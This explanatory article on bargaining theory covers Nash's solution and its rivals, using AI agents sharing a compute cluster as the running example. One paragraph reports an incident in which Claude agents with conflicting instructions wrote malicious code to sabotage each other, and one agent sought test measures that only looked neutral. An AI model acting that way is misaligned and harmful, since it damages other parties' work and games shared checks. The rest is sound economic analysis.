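# Bargaining theory and bargaining failure between AI agents

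## What is a bargaining problem, and what counts as failure?

Bargaining theory is the part of economics and game theory that studies how parties share the gains from an agreement, and why they sometimes lose those gains by failing to agree. A bargaining problem is a situation in which several agreements would benefit every party, but the parties prefer different ones. Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) gives house sales, wage talks, coalition governments and arms treaties as examples. AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, face such problems too. Some already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

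Suppose two agents, A and B, must divide 24 hours on a computing cluster. A values each hour at 1, while B values each hour at 1/2 and can use at most 16 hours. Without an agreement, neither gets any time. Both gain from almost any division, but each would like most of the hours.

### The parts of the problem

The values 1 and 1/2 are utilities, numbers that express how much a party wants an outcome. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived such numbers from choices between lotteries, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In this example, B's utility is 0 for no hours and 8 for 16 hours. The utility of 8 hours then depends on which gamble between 16 hours and no hours B likes exactly as much as 8 hours for certain. If that gamble is a fair coin toss, 8 hours has a utility of 4, halfway between 0 and 8.

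The lotteries determine the utility of every other outcome relative to the two end points, but the values of the end points were chosen arbitrarily. If u describes a party's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Nash removed part of this freedom by setting the utility of no cooperation to zero. The size of the unit is still arbitrary, so we can't conclude from the numbers 1 and 1/2 alone that A wants an hour twice as badly as B. That comparison requires a common measure, such as money.

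Write u for A's utility and v for B's. A needs u hours to reach a utility of u, and B needs 2v hours to reach a utility of v, so the 24 hours limit them to u + 2v ≤ 24. B's cap of 16 hours means that v ≤ 8. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities (u, v) that the parties could reach by some agreement. Here, those are the pairs that meet both limits, with neither number negative. On a graph, they form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (24, 0), (8, 8) and (0, 8).

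Nash assumed that the feasible set is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Lotteries justify this assumption because they let the parties reach the points in between. If A and B toss a coin between (24, 0) and (8, 8), their expected utilities are (16, 4), the midpoint. They could get the same utilities by giving A 16 hours and B 8, but lotteries matter when the parties cannot physically split what they want.

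The disagreement point is what the parties get if they never agree, which is (0, 0) in this case. An outside option, by contrast, is what a party gets by leaving the talks for good to take an alternative. A would have one if another cluster offered it five hours. Muthoo's example is a house seller who holds a fixed offer from a second buyer.

The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements where no party can do better without another doing worse. For the cluster, it is the sloping edge from (24, 0) to (8, 8), where A loses two units of utility for each unit B gains. The flat edge from (0, 8) to (8, 8) is not part of the frontier, except at (8, 8). Elsewhere on that edge, B already has all the hours it can use, and A could take more without making B worse off.

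Surplus is the total value an agreement gives the parties beyond what they have without it. In Muthoo's house sale, Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so the surplus is £20,000 at any price between those limits. In the cluster example, if both agents measured their values in the same money, the surplus would be 24 with every hour going to A but only 16 at (8, 8). Moving any hour from A to B changes the surplus as well as how it is shared.

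An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose A and B each write down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands total 24 hours or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Demands of 12 and 12 are an equilibrium because A would lose everything by asking for 13 and lose an hour by asking for 11, and the same is true for B. Demands of 16 and 8 or 20 and 4 are also equilibria. So are demands of 24 and 24, even though both agents get nothing, because neither can do better by changing only its own demand.

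### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

Some failures to cooperate are not bargaining failures. The table shows four small games in which two parties choose simultaneously, and the numbers are their payoffs. The first two come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), and the other two from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems.

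| Game | Both take the first option | They choose differently | Both take the second option | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Either match |
| Bach or Stravinsky, asymmetric version | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | Either match |
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate or defect) | −1, −1 | −3 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | −2, −2 | Both defect |
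| Chicken (yield or drive on) | 0, 0 | −1 for the one who yields, 1 for the other | −10, −10 | One yields, the other drives on |

In pure coordination, the parties care only about matching. They may still fail to match, for instance because of a noisy line, but neither has a reason to hold out. Bach or Stravinsky is a bargaining problem. Two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach (a payoff of 4, against 2 for Stravinsky) and the other prefers Stravinsky (2, against 1 for Bach). Each would rather go to the less-liked concert than spend the evening alone, but each wants the other to give way.

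In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, it is clear what cooperation would be, but each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end at −2 when they could have had −1. Parties to a bargaining problem have trouble agreeing on one concert, but once they agree, they have no such temptation to defect. Stastny and colleagues pointed out that research on cooperation between learning agents had concentrated on games like the prisoner's dilemma, with one obvious cooperative outcome. Success in those games is therefore little evidence of how agents would choose among several such outcomes.

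Social dilemmas and bargaining problems overlap. Clifton lists Chicken as a social dilemma, but it also fits Stastny and colleagues' definition of a bargaining problem, because it has two equilibria on its Pareto frontier and the drivers prefer different ones. Many real negotiations also involve both kinds of problem, since the parties must first choose a deal and then resist breaking it.

Bargaining is easier when the parties' positions are symmetric. If the concert payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin would be the natural solution, because it treats two identically placed people identically. The cluster problem lacks this symmetry. Dividing the hours equally gives utilities of (12, 6), while equalizing utilities gives (8, 8), so each agent can call the division it prefers the equal one.

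### The forms of failure

A bargaining failure is any outcome below the Pareto frontier. The most visible form is impasse, in which talks end without a deal although a mutually beneficial one existed. LLM agents (large language models set up to make, accept and reject offers) reach impasse fairly often in some settings. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) covers 1,080 bargaining trials, of which 330 ended without agreement. *Sharing the Road* (2026), on a similar traffic problem, includes two transcripts with different outcomes. In one, the agents' claims added up to 1.10 times what was available in the first round, 1.05 times in the second and exactly 1.00 in the third, which made a deal. In the other, the agents kept justifying their positions for five rounds and their claims never became compatible.

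Two agents can fail to trade even when both know that a good deal exists. In an exchange reproduced in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 bargained over the price of a single good, with a limit of four messages. Each knew its own value or cost, and both knew that some price would profit them both. A safeguard in the experiment blocked the trade, and both received zero.

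Delay is a milder failure. Suppose A and B argue while the cluster stands idle, and agree to equal shares only after six of the 24 hours have passed. Each gets nine hours, so the outcome is (9, 4.5), whereas an equal split at the start would have given (12, 6). Muthoo's examples are a wage agreement reached after a long strike and a peace settlement reached after a war.

A prompt deal can also fall below the frontier. This failure is harder to notice because everyone gains, and a count of completed deals would include it as a success. In a barter example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack own nine small goods between them. If Bill trades a book (worth 2 to Bill, 4 to Jack) for Jack's toy (worth 4 to Bill, 1 to Jack), Bill gains 2 and Jack gains 3. If Bill instead traded the book, a whip, a ball and a bat for the toy, a pen and a knife, Bill would gain 12 and Jack would gain 5.

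When agents bargain for people, the utilities that matter are the people's, so a trade can be efficient by the agents' estimates but inefficient by their owners' actual preferences. In *Project Swap* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, company employees sent agents to trade books for them after a short chat about their tastes. The agents' rankings of books matched their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented.

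The worst form of bargaining failure is costly conflict, in which the parties spend resources on harming each other or on seizing what they could have divided. Clifton gives an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. The first would win a war with probability p, and war costs each country c, so the expected value of fighting is pd − c for the first and (1 − p)d − c for the second. If they agree on p, they can draw lots for the territory with the same odds instead, which leaves each better off by c. For example, if the territory is worth 10, p is 0.6 and c is 2, war is worth 4 to the first country and 2 to the second, while the lottery is worth 6 and 4.

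Something close to this happened in 2026. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) reports that Anthropic told several Claude agents on one virtual machine to convert the same software, each into a different programming language, and that the agents began to attack one another. In Anthropic's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other*, some agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human. In several episodes, agents proposed a performance contest between the languages, which resembles Powell's lottery. But the dispute then moved from the language to the test, because the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would merely appear neutral enough for the others to accept.

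### When no deal is the right result

Talks that end without a deal have not necessarily failed. Muthoo imagines that the housing market picks up while Aruna and Mohan haggle over Aruna's house, so that it is now worth £80,000 to Aruna and £75,000 to Mohan. No price suits both any longer, so they should end the talks without a deal. A seller and a buyer can gain from a trade only if the buyer's reservation price (the highest price the buyer will pay) is at least as high as the seller's (the lowest the seller will accept).

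A good negotiator therefore has to close the deals that are worth having and refuse the rest. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills in five models, most of them released in 2025. In its 15,000 negotiations, neither side knew the other's reservation price. When a beneficial deal existed, the models closed it about 86% to 98% of the time on average, depending on the model and its role. When none existed, sellers sometimes accepted a losing price. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of such cases when the buyer was o3, also from OpenAI. An evaluator who only counted agreements would have scored those losses as successes.

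### Why failure is puzzling

Suppose A and B end with nothing, even though the division (12, 6) was available the whole time and either of them could have proposed it. Why would rational agents fail to agree on it?

Nash assumed that bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences, and he thought it reasonable to suppose that two such people would simply agree. Some economists expect AI agents to bring the world closer to this ideal by making negotiation so cheap that few good deals would go unmade. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) cites their phrase for this, a "Coasean Singularity", after Ronald Coase, the economist associated with the idea that parties who can bargain at no cost will reach efficient deals.

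Agents may fail to agree even when negotiating takes little time or money. Muthoo observes that if the parties lose nothing by haggling, each can keep demanding its favourite terms forever, because nothing presses it to concede. Agents can also fail because their rules are incompatible. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two. They will never trade, whatever the licence is worth to them. A designer who knew the other agent's rule could easily fix this, so the next question is what the parties know about each other.

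There are six proposed explanations for failure between more capable bargainers. A party may have private information that it has reason to misstate, the parties may commit to incompatible demands, or they may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep a deal. The stakes may also be impossible to divide, the parties may have conflicting ideas of fairness, or good deals may be hard to find. Clifton gives little weight to indivisible stakes, since a lottery can divide the chance of getting them.

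Several of these explanations are relevant to AI systems from different developers. Stastny and colleagues consider two companies that each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without consulting the other, so each system's habits of demanding and conceding are in place before the two meet. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents closed 186 real sales on behalf of 69 employees, with no human stepping in, but every agent was a Claude model, so this encouraging result does not cover systems from different developers. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) argues that making each system faithful to its owner is not enough either. Two perfectly loyal agents inherit whatever conflict of interest their owners have, and they may also inherit different views of how to resolve it.

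## Which agreement does Nash's solution choose, and why?

In the cluster example, Nash's solution gives each agent 12 hours, for utilities of (12, 6). The product of these utilities is 72, higher than at any other feasible point. Nash derived the rule of maximizing this product from four simpler requirements.

Nash developed his bargaining solution as an undergraduate, for an elective course in international economics, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). He wanted to know how much the chance to bargain should be worth to each party. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had found such values only for two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Nash's paper lists properties that a reasonable outcome should have, known as axioms, and proves that only one rule has them all. It does not model offers and replies.

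### The four axioms

Pareto optimality means that the parties never accept an agreement when another would be better for both. This rules out giving each agent six hours and leaving the cluster idle for the other 12. The usual justification, given in Kıbrıs's *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008), is that rational negotiators would not end their talks at a point they could both improve on. Because the axiom assumes that bargaining never fails, Nash's solution describes what successful bargainers agree on but cannot explain why others reach no agreement.

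The symmetry axiom requires the parties to get equal utilities if they could swap places without changing the feasible set or the disagreement point. In the symmetric version of the concert problem, only the fair coin toss meets both this axiom and Pareto optimality. The axiom rules out favouring a party for anything the utilities don't reflect, such as its name or a tougher manner. Nash saw it as expressing the parties' equal bargaining skill.

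The agreement must also be independent of the units and zero points of the utilities, since these are arbitrary. Nash built this requirement into the model without listing it as a numbered condition. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) lists it separately. The requirement rules out any method that compares one party's utilities with the other's. Suppose A and B choose the split that gives them equal utility, which is eight hours for A and 16 for B. If someone then records B's value per hour as 1 instead of 1/2, the same method gives them 12 hours each, although neither agent's preferences have changed.

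Independence of irrelevant alternatives says that if some agreements become unavailable, but the one the parties would have chosen remains, they should still choose it. Nash argued that two rational people who regard a bargain as fair should be willing to promise not to pursue anything outside some smaller set that contains it. They would then face the smaller problem, so it should have the same solution. The axiom rules out methods that depend on each party's best possible outcome, such as dividing the gains in proportion to those outcomes.

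### The theorem and its proof

Only one rule meets all four axioms. If the parties get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, the rule chooses the feasible pair (u, v) that maximises

(u − d₁)(v − d₂),

considering only pairs that leave neither party worse off than disagreement would.

In the cluster example, d₁ and d₂ are zero, and u = 24 − 2v along the frontier. The product is therefore v(24 − 2v), which peaks at 72 when v = 6. At both (8, 8) and (16, 4), it is 64. If A kept four of the hours even without a deal, the rule would maximise (u − 4)v instead. A would then get 14 hours, its original four plus half of the other 20. The theorem takes this disagreement point as fixed. Kuhn and colleagues note that Nash later extended the solution to parties who choose what to threaten if the talks fail.

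The proof for the cluster has four steps:

1. Measure A's utility in units of 12 and B's in units of 6, so that u' = u/12 and v' = v/6. The point (12, 6) becomes (1, 1). The limit on hours, u + 2v ≤ 24, becomes u' + v' ≤ 2, and B's cap, v ≤ 8, becomes v' ≤ 4/3.
2. Ignore the cap for a moment, as if B could use all 24 hours. The feasible set is then a triangle that looks the same when the agents swap places. Symmetry requires equal utilities, and Pareto optimality requires a point on the line u' + v' = 2. Only (1, 1) meets both requirements.
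3. Restore the cap. This removes some agreements, but (1, 1) is still available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is still the choice.
4. Return to the original units. Since the choice of units cannot affect the agreement, the solution is (12, 6).

The same steps work for any convex feasible set, starting from the point where the product is highest. Convexity matters because it keeps the whole set on or below the line u' + v' = 2. If the parties could also reach (1.8, 0.4), which lies above the line, then by convexity they could reach every point between it and (1, 1), including (1.08, 0.94). The product there is about 1.015, which contradicts the assumption that the highest product is 1, at (1, 1).

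Lotteries provide this convexity when the goods can't be finely divided. If A and B could book the cluster only in eight-hour blocks, (16, 4) and (8, 8) would tie with a product of 64, and the rule would not select a single agreement. A fair coin toss between them has expected utilities of (12, 6) and a product of 72, so the rule selects the toss. If the 24 hours came as one block, the solution would be a fair coin toss for the whole block. Nash accepted that a fair bargain could leave one party with nothing, provided that both had a chance beforehand.

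Roth found that the theorem doesn't need full Pareto optimality, only that both parties gain something. Suppose a rule chose (6, 3), wasting half the hours. Halving every utility gives a new feasible set that lies inside the old one and still contains (6, 3), so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to choose (6, 3) again. But independence of units requires it to choose half the old outcome, (3, 1.5). A wasteful rule must therefore break one of these two axioms.

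### Unequal bargaining power

Symmetry is the natural axiom to drop if one party bargains better than the other. Kıbrıs describes the rules that remain, the weighted Nash solutions. They maximise

(u − d₁)^p (v − d₂)^(1 − p),

where p is A's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. Equal power means that p = 1/2, which gives the original solution. In the cluster example, A gets a fraction p of the hours as long as B can use the rest. With p = 2/3, A gets 16 hours. With p = 1/3, A gets eight and the utilities are (8, 8), so the division that equalises utilities is also the one that results when B has twice A's power.

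The weights make the theory more realistic but harder to test. Every division on the cluster's frontier maximises the weighted product for some p, so an observer who infers p from the outcome can explain any efficient deal. To predict a deal, the observer must estimate p from other evidence, such as the same parties' earlier negotiations.

The economist Thomas Schelling had a deeper objection to symmetry. His RAND Corporation paper *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* argues that the pure bargaining game without moves, which Nash and others analysed, may not exist. If real bargaining always involves moves, such as speaking first or making a commitment, two parties with identical utilities may still be in different positions. *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* (Innocenti, 2008) contrasts Schelling's view with that of the economist John Harsanyi,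 who derived Nash's solution from a model of how bargainers make concessions.

### How concessions could lead to the same point

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that model in 1930, two decades before Nash's paper. Harsanyi connected it to Nash's solution in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956). Dias and Vetschera set out the argument step by step in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (2019).

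Suppose A proposes 18 hours for itself and six for B, with utilities of (18, 3), while B proposes a split with utilities of (8, 8). A can accept 8 for certain or hold out for 18 and risk a breakdown that leaves it with nothing. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is below (18 − 8)/18, or 55.6%. For B, the limit is (8 − 3)/8, or 62.5%. A's limit is lower, so A concedes. The agents then repeat the comparison with the new proposals. The table shows one possible series of concessions.

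| Round | A's proposal | B's proposal | Risk A can bear | Risk B can bear | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (18, 3) | (8, 8) | 55.6% | 62.5% | A |
| 2 | (15, 4.5) | (8, 8) | 46.7% | 43.8% | B |
| 3 | (15, 4.5) | (11, 6.5) | 26.7% | 30.8% | A |
| 4 | (12, 6) | (11, 6.5) | 8.3% | 7.7% | B, by accepting |

Algebra shows why this process leads to Nash's solution. If A proposes (u₁, v₁) and B proposes (u₂, v₂), A can bear less risk when (u₁ − u₂)/u₁ < (v₂ − v₁)/v₂, which simplifies to u₁v₁ < u₂v₂. The party that must concede is therefore always the one whose proposal has the lower product. To make the other party concede next, it must make a proposal with a higher product than the other party's. The products rise from 54 and 64 in the first round to 72 in the last, where neither agent can raise them further.

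The model is an odd description of how people bargain. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objected that the parties ignore all earlier concessions and keep comparing their own demand with total capitulation. By the third round, A has seen B concede and should expect a deal somewhere between the two proposals. Dias and Vetschera add that each party worries that the other will quit but never considers quitting itself.

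In their repaired version, a party quits only if a better offer arrives from elsewhere, and each party has some degree of confidence that the final deal will be close to its own proposal. If the two are equally confident, they still reach Nash's solution. Otherwise they reach a weighted version of it, with weights proportional to their confidence. If A were twice as confident as B, A would get 16 hours, even if it had no grounds for that confidence. The result also requires concave utilities, meaning that each extra hour is worth no more than the one before. Without concavity, parties that search only nearby proposals can stop at a local peak of the product and miss the highest one.

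Nash also wanted to model the negotiation itself. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) derives a solution twice, once from axioms and once by treating the steps of the negotiation as moves in a game. Harsanyi told the 1994 seminar that the second approach helped turn game theorists towards such models in the 1970s. That approach also gives the product rule some support that does not depend on accepting the axioms.

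### Are irrelevant alternatives irrelevant?

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed axiom. Suppose B's cap falls from 16 hours to 12. The agreement (12, 6) is still available, so Nash's solution stays the same. But B now gets all the time it can use, while A gets only half of what it could use. If B had no cap, each agent would get half of its best outcome. It seems strange that B's best outcome can shrink so much without B losing any time.

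In *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Thomson (2022) notes that Nash had misgivings about the axiom by 1953 and that the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa criticised it in 1957. They pointed out that a change in the feasible set can favour one party, and so would seem to call for a different agreement. The lower cap removes only agreements that B would have liked, so by their argument A should get more. Thomson prefers the neutral name "contraction independence", which leaves open whether the lost agreements are irrelevant. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived a rival solution from different axioms.

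Zeuthen's model suggests a defense of Nash's solution. A lower cap limits what B can demand at the start, but each later comparison involves only the two current proposals and the breakdown outcome. The cap changes neither agent's loss from a breakdown at (12, 6), so it gives A no new leverage. This defense is good if the agents' only source of power is the threat of breakdown, but weaker if they also argue about who has given up more, because B can no longer point to the better outcomes it gave up.

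The product rule can also be derived without this axiom. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* replaces it with a principle of justice named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. An outcome fails their test if the agents could both do better than its mirror image, in which they swap utilities. For example, if we rescale B's utility so that (8, 8) becomes (8, 10), the mirror image is (10, 8), which is (10, 6.4) in the original units. The agents can reach that point with 22.8 hours and share the remaining 1.2, so (8, 8) fails. Any outcome with a product below 72 fails for some choice of units, and only (12, 6) passes for every choice.

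### Do utilities contain everything that matters?

Nash's solution depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point. If B paid for the cluster, or if B runs hospital scans while A tests advertisements, the solution is still 12 hours each as long as the utilities are the same, including those without a deal. The assumption that only utilities matter is often called welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to it. Because of independence of units, the split would also stay the same if every hour became ten times as valuable to B.

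Attitudes to risk do affect the outcome. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff t between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If the candidate's utility is t and the Union's is 1 − t, Nash's solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate is more averse to risk, with a utility of √t, the tariff falls to 1/3. A more cautious party may well have to accept less in practice, but its caution is hardly a fair reason for giving it less.

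One defence is that Nash was not offering a theory of justice. Kıbrıs distinguishes using a bargaining rule to predict what negotiators will agree on from using it to advise them, as an arbitrator would. As a prediction, Nash's solution can ignore the hospital scans if the bargainers would ignore them too, and it can be tested against evidence of how people and machines actually bargain. The defence is weaker for arbitration, because an arbitrator who gives A and B 12 hours each has decided that need and ownership should not count, which is a judgement about fairness. Kıbrıs accepts that different applications may call for different axioms, so an arbitrator who thinks the scans matter more has good reason to use another rule.

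## How do the rival solutions differ, and can utilities be compared?

Nash's solution gives A and B 12 hours each. Of three well-known alternatives, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 14.4 hours, the egalitarian solution gives A 8, and the utilitarian solution gives A all 24.

### Kalai–Smorodinsky: the same fraction of each party's best

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from the best outcome each party could hope for without leaving the other worse off than no deal would. Write m₁ and m₂ for these best utilities. The solution is the highest feasible point at which

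(u − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (v − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂),

so both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In the cluster example, A's best is 24 and B's is 8, so u = 3v. Putting this into u + 2v = 24 gives v = 4.8 and u = 14.4. A gets 14.4 hours and B gets 9.6, and each agent reaches 60% of its best outcome.

B's 16-hour cap affects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, although it made no difference to Nash's. If B could use all 24 hours, its best utility would be 12, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give each agent 12 hours. The cap therefore reduces B's share by 2.4 hours, even though B could still use 12 hours under it. Independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out such a change, but A could reply that 12 hours each would give B three quarters of what it can use and A only half.

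Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the disputed axiom with one that Kıbrıs calls individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, a party should not end up with less when new agreements become possible and the other party's best outcome stays the same. Nash's solution lacks this property. Suppose a better scheduler lets B's jobs run in the gaps between A's, and the agents can now also reach (20, 5) and any lottery between that point and the old agreements. Their best outcomes are still 24 for A and 8 for B. The highest product is now 100, at (20, 5), so Nash's solution cuts B's utility from 6 to 5, even though B could now get 7 with A still at 12. If B expected to bargain by Nash's rule, it would have a reason to block the scheduler. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (14.4, 4.8) to about (17.1, 5.7), so both agents gain.

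Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies individual monotonicity, Pareto optimality, symmetry and independence of units. To see why, we measure each agent's utility as a fraction of its best, so the solution for the original cluster becomes (0.6, 0.6). We then discard all agreements except mixtures of (0.6, 0.6), (1, 0), (0, 1) and no deal, and agreements worse than such a mixture for both agents. The remaining problem is symmetric, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality the agents must choose (0.6, 0.6). Restoring the discarded agreements does not change either agent's best outcome, so by individual monotonicity neither may lose. Since (0.6, 0.6) is also on the frontier of the full problem, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the choice remains (0.6, 0.6).

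### Egalitarian: equal gains

Kalai (1977) proposed the egalitarian solution in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. It gives both parties the same gain over disagreement and makes that gain as large as possible. In symbols, it maximises the smaller of u − d₁ and v − d₂. For the cluster, the solution is u = v = 8, with 8 hours for A and 16 for B.

The egalitarian solution's characteristic axiom is strong monotonicity, which says that no party should lose when new agreements become possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates this axiom. When B's cap is removed, the feasible set grows, but A drops from 14.4 hours to 12. The egalitarian split stays at (8, 8). *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends the idea to larger groups in which some members can form coalitions, and shows that, given some other weak axioms, only egalitarian solutions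 are monotonic.

This guarantee can waste resources. If B could use only 12 hours, its utility could not exceed 6, and the egalitarian solution would be (6, 6). That uses 18 hours and leaves the cluster idle for six. Giving A the idle hours would avoid the waste and yield utilities of (12, 6). But if B's cap then rose back to 16, equal gains would again require (8, 8), and A would lose four hours because B could use more. In this example, the agents cannot have both full efficiency and strong monotonicity.

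The egalitarian solution also gives the same result when the parties bargain in stages. Kalai called this property "step-by-step negotiations", according to *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*. Suppose A and B divide 12 of the hours today and the other 12 tomorrow, with today's deal as tomorrow's disagreement point. The egalitarian solution gives (4, 4) and then (8, 8), the same as dividing all the hours at once. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives (6, 3) and then about (12.5, 5.7), so A loses almost two hours by bargaining in stages. Agents that used the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would also have to bargain over the agenda.

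### Utilitarian: the largest total

The utilitarian solution maximises u + v. Since an hour is worth 1 to A and 1/2 to B, A gets all 24 hours and B gets nothing.

The usual argument for such a harsh rule comes from choices under uncertainty. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a Pareto-optimal rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies a linearity condition. In effect, the parties must get the same expected utilities whether they settle before or after they learn which problem they face.

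For example, suppose a coin toss will decide tomorrow's workloads, and neither agent has a cap. On heads, an hour is worth 1 to A and 1/2 to B, and on tails these values are swapped. If the agents wait for the toss and then use Nash's solution, each gets 12 hours and expects a utility of 9. If they agree before the toss, they can promise every hour to whichever agent will value it more, and each then expects 12. The utilitarian solution gives this better result whether they apply it before or after the toss, but the agent who loses the toss must accept getting no hours.

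Myerson also considered a weaker condition, that no party should lose by settling early. Together with Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it allows only utilitarian and egalitarian rules.

John Harsanyi gave another argument for adding utilities in 1955. He asked how a society should rank outcomes and concluded that, under certain conditions, the ranking must follow a weighted average of individual utilities. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, object that welfare analysis built on this result can overlook how the benefits are distributed. The outcome that gives B zero hours is an extreme example of an uneven distribution.

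The utilitarian rule also ignores the disagreement point. If B kept four hours without a deal, the rule would still give all 24 to A, and B would refuse. Kıbrıs notes that we can fix this by considering only agreements that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. B would then keep its four hours but gain nothing from the deal.

Nash's solution is a kind of compromise between raising the total utility and protecting the worse-off party. According to *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution*, when new agreements become possible in a two-party problem, Nash's solution never lowers either the smaller utility or the sum without raising the other. With the new scheduler, for example, the smaller utility fell from 6 to 5 while the sum rose from 18 to 25. Other rules share this property, but only Nash's also satisfies the other standard axioms. With three or more parties,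 no rule can satisfy both this property and those axioms.

The table compares the four solutions. The utilitarian entries assume a symmetric way of breaking ties.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Weak form only | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of units | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
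| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |

### What happens when the units change

The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions depend on the units of utility. Doubling B's utilities moves the egalitarian split to 12 hours each. An hour then counts as 1 unit of utility for both agents, so the utilitarian rule accepts any division that uses all the hours.

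Giving every agent's best outcome a value of 1 and its disagreement outcome a value of 0 puts their utilities on a common scale, but the choice of scale is still arbitrary. An hour is then worth 1/24 to A and 1/16 to B, so the utilitarian rule gives B all 16 hours it can use and leaves A with eight, which almost reverses the rule's original answer. The egalitarian rule, on the same scale, becomes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

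| Hours for A and B | Original units | B's utilities doubled | Each agent's best set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 14.4 and 9.6 | 14.4 and 9.6 | 14.4 and 9.6 |
| Egalitarian | 8 and 16 | 12 and 12 | 14.4 and 9.6 |
| Utilitarian | 24 and 0 | Any full division | 8 and 16 |

Setting every best outcome to 1 is a moral assumption, because it treats each agent's complete success as equally important. It also makes each of B's hours count for more, because B can use fewer of them. Without the cap, an hour would be worth 1/24 to each agent, and the utilitarian rule would favor neither agent. There is no obvious reason why an agent with a smaller job should have a stronger claim to each hour.

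In the column where B's utilities are doubled, Nash's solution coincides with the egalitarian one and is also among the utilitarian choices. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) credits Harsanyi with showing in 1959 that a scale with this property always exists, not just in the cluster example. So we could see Nash's solution as what egalitarians and utilitarians would agree on if that scale were the right way to compare the parties. But the scale comes from the shape of the bargaining problem and may not reflect how much the parties actually gain.

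### Can one party's utility be compared with another's?

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing utility levels, such as whether one person is better off than another, from comparing utility differences, such as which friend would gain more from a spare concert ticket. Utilitarians need to compare only differences, since adding a constant to someone's utility doesn't affect which outcome has the largest sum. The philosopher John Rawls's principle of helping the worst-off requires comparing levels. The egalitarian bargaining solution resembles Rawls's principle, but it needs only differences because it compares gains from the disagreement point.

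Many economists have denied that comparing utilities between people makes sense. Lionel Robbins was an influential opponent of such comparisons in the 1930s, and *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) describes their impossibility as the orthodox view in economics. List compares the problem to translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that incompatible translations of a language could fit everything its speakers do. Similarly, if A's and B's choices are our only evidence, we can double B's utilities and still fit every choice either of them makes. List concludes that even the strongest evidence would not settle the matter by itself. We could still settle it in a principled way by giving certain situations moral significance or by assuming a fixed link between utility and something we can observe.

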